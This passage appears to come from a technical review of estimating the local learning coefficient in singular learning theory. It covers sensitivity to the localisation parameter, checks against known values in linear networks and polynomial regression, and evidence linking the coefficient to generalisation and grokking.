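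The user must choose the step size, the number of steps, how many early samples to discard, and γ. If γ is too small, the samples move into neighbouring minima, and if it is too large, they miss part of the basin around θ*. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) chooses a γ for which small changes to it hardly affect the estimate.

A quadratic loss shows how much γ can matter. If the Hessian has eigenvalues hᵢ, perfect sampling gives

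2λ̂ = Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + γ log n/n).

This is Maddox and colleagues' effective dimension with α = γ log n/n. For nonzero curvatures, the correction disappears as n grows, but at finite n the estimate depends on γ and on the parameterisation. Lau and colleagues prove that the theoretical coefficient, by contrast, is unchanged by smooth, invertible changes of the weights. Weakening the pull towards θ*, which enlarges the neighbourhood, raises the estimate on a quadratic loss, but *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the neighbourhood can never raise the theoretical coefficient.

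### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks are the most realistic models with known learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues estimated these coefficients in linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely matched Aoyagi's exact values. The estimates were also accurate at solutions found by stochastic gradient descent, where the same data were used to find the solution and to estimate its coefficient.

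Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the method on smaller models. For linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units, the theoretical coefficient is 100r − 0.5r² when the true map has rank r. The curve fitted to the estimates contains the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², so it has the right shape, but both terms are about 13% too small in magnitude. These networks have no spare hidden units, so the test covers only the redundancy that arises because different weights can give the same matrix product.

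Polynomial regression gave a larger discrepancy. The model is regular, so λ should be half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval. Lakkapragada suggests that the restricted inputs create singularities because different polynomials could agree on the interval. This explanation cannot be right, since two polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical.

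The quadratic formula offers a better explanation. Lakkapragada used 500 examples and γ = 1, so γ log n/n is about 0.012. For inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and noise of variance one, the curvature for the coefficient of x³ is only 0.002. Taken alone, that coefficient adds about 0.08 to the estimate instead of 0.5, and higher powers add even less. Polynomials of degree 500 or more also have more coefficients than examples, so the training loss is completely flat in some directions. The estimate can therefore be low because the data barely constrain some parameters, even if the model is identifiable.

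### Predicting the gap or detecting stages of training

In ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum each lowered the estimated coefficient and raised test accuracy. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so the coefficient distinguished networks that training loss could not. This is the most direct evidence linking the coefficient to generalisation in a standard image classifier. But the experiment varied one setting at a time within one architecture, and the networks' true coefficients are unknown, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between networks trained in similar ways.

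The same settings also change simpler measures of flatness. Naganuma and colleagues cite work by Kaur, Cohen and Lipton in which higher learning rates reduced the largest Hessian eigenvalue, but the benefit for generalisation disappeared at larger batch sizes. A convincing test of the coefficient would need many networks, several architectures and a comparison with measures that take less computation.

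Lakkapragada warns about comparing architectures, though only in a footnote and without figures. On a sine-wave regression task, a wide ReLU network that memorised the data had a lower estimated coefficient than a linear model that generalised using sine and cosine features. A good measure of the generalisation gap should be higher for the network that memorised.

Other experiments follow the coefficient during training. Many study *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later starts to predict new data correctly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) plots the estimated coefficient alongside the training and validation losses, and reports that the coefficient tracks the onset of generalisation across different data sets, widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay. The coefficient and the gap change at about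 the same time within a single run, but this does not establish that the coefficient can predict the size of the gap in another network.

Predicting the timing has proved harder. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on modular addition, 168 of which grokked, and tested whether the change in free energy, which combines the loss with λ log n, predicted how long the transition took. The relationship had the expected direction but explained little of the variation. In a second experiment, with 60 very small networks that pass through several stages, even the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions.

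*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, reports that changes in the estimated coefficient coincide with recognisable stages in how a transformer's internal structure forms. Researchers have mostly matched these changes to known events after training had finished. According to the review, nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict such a transition in advance.
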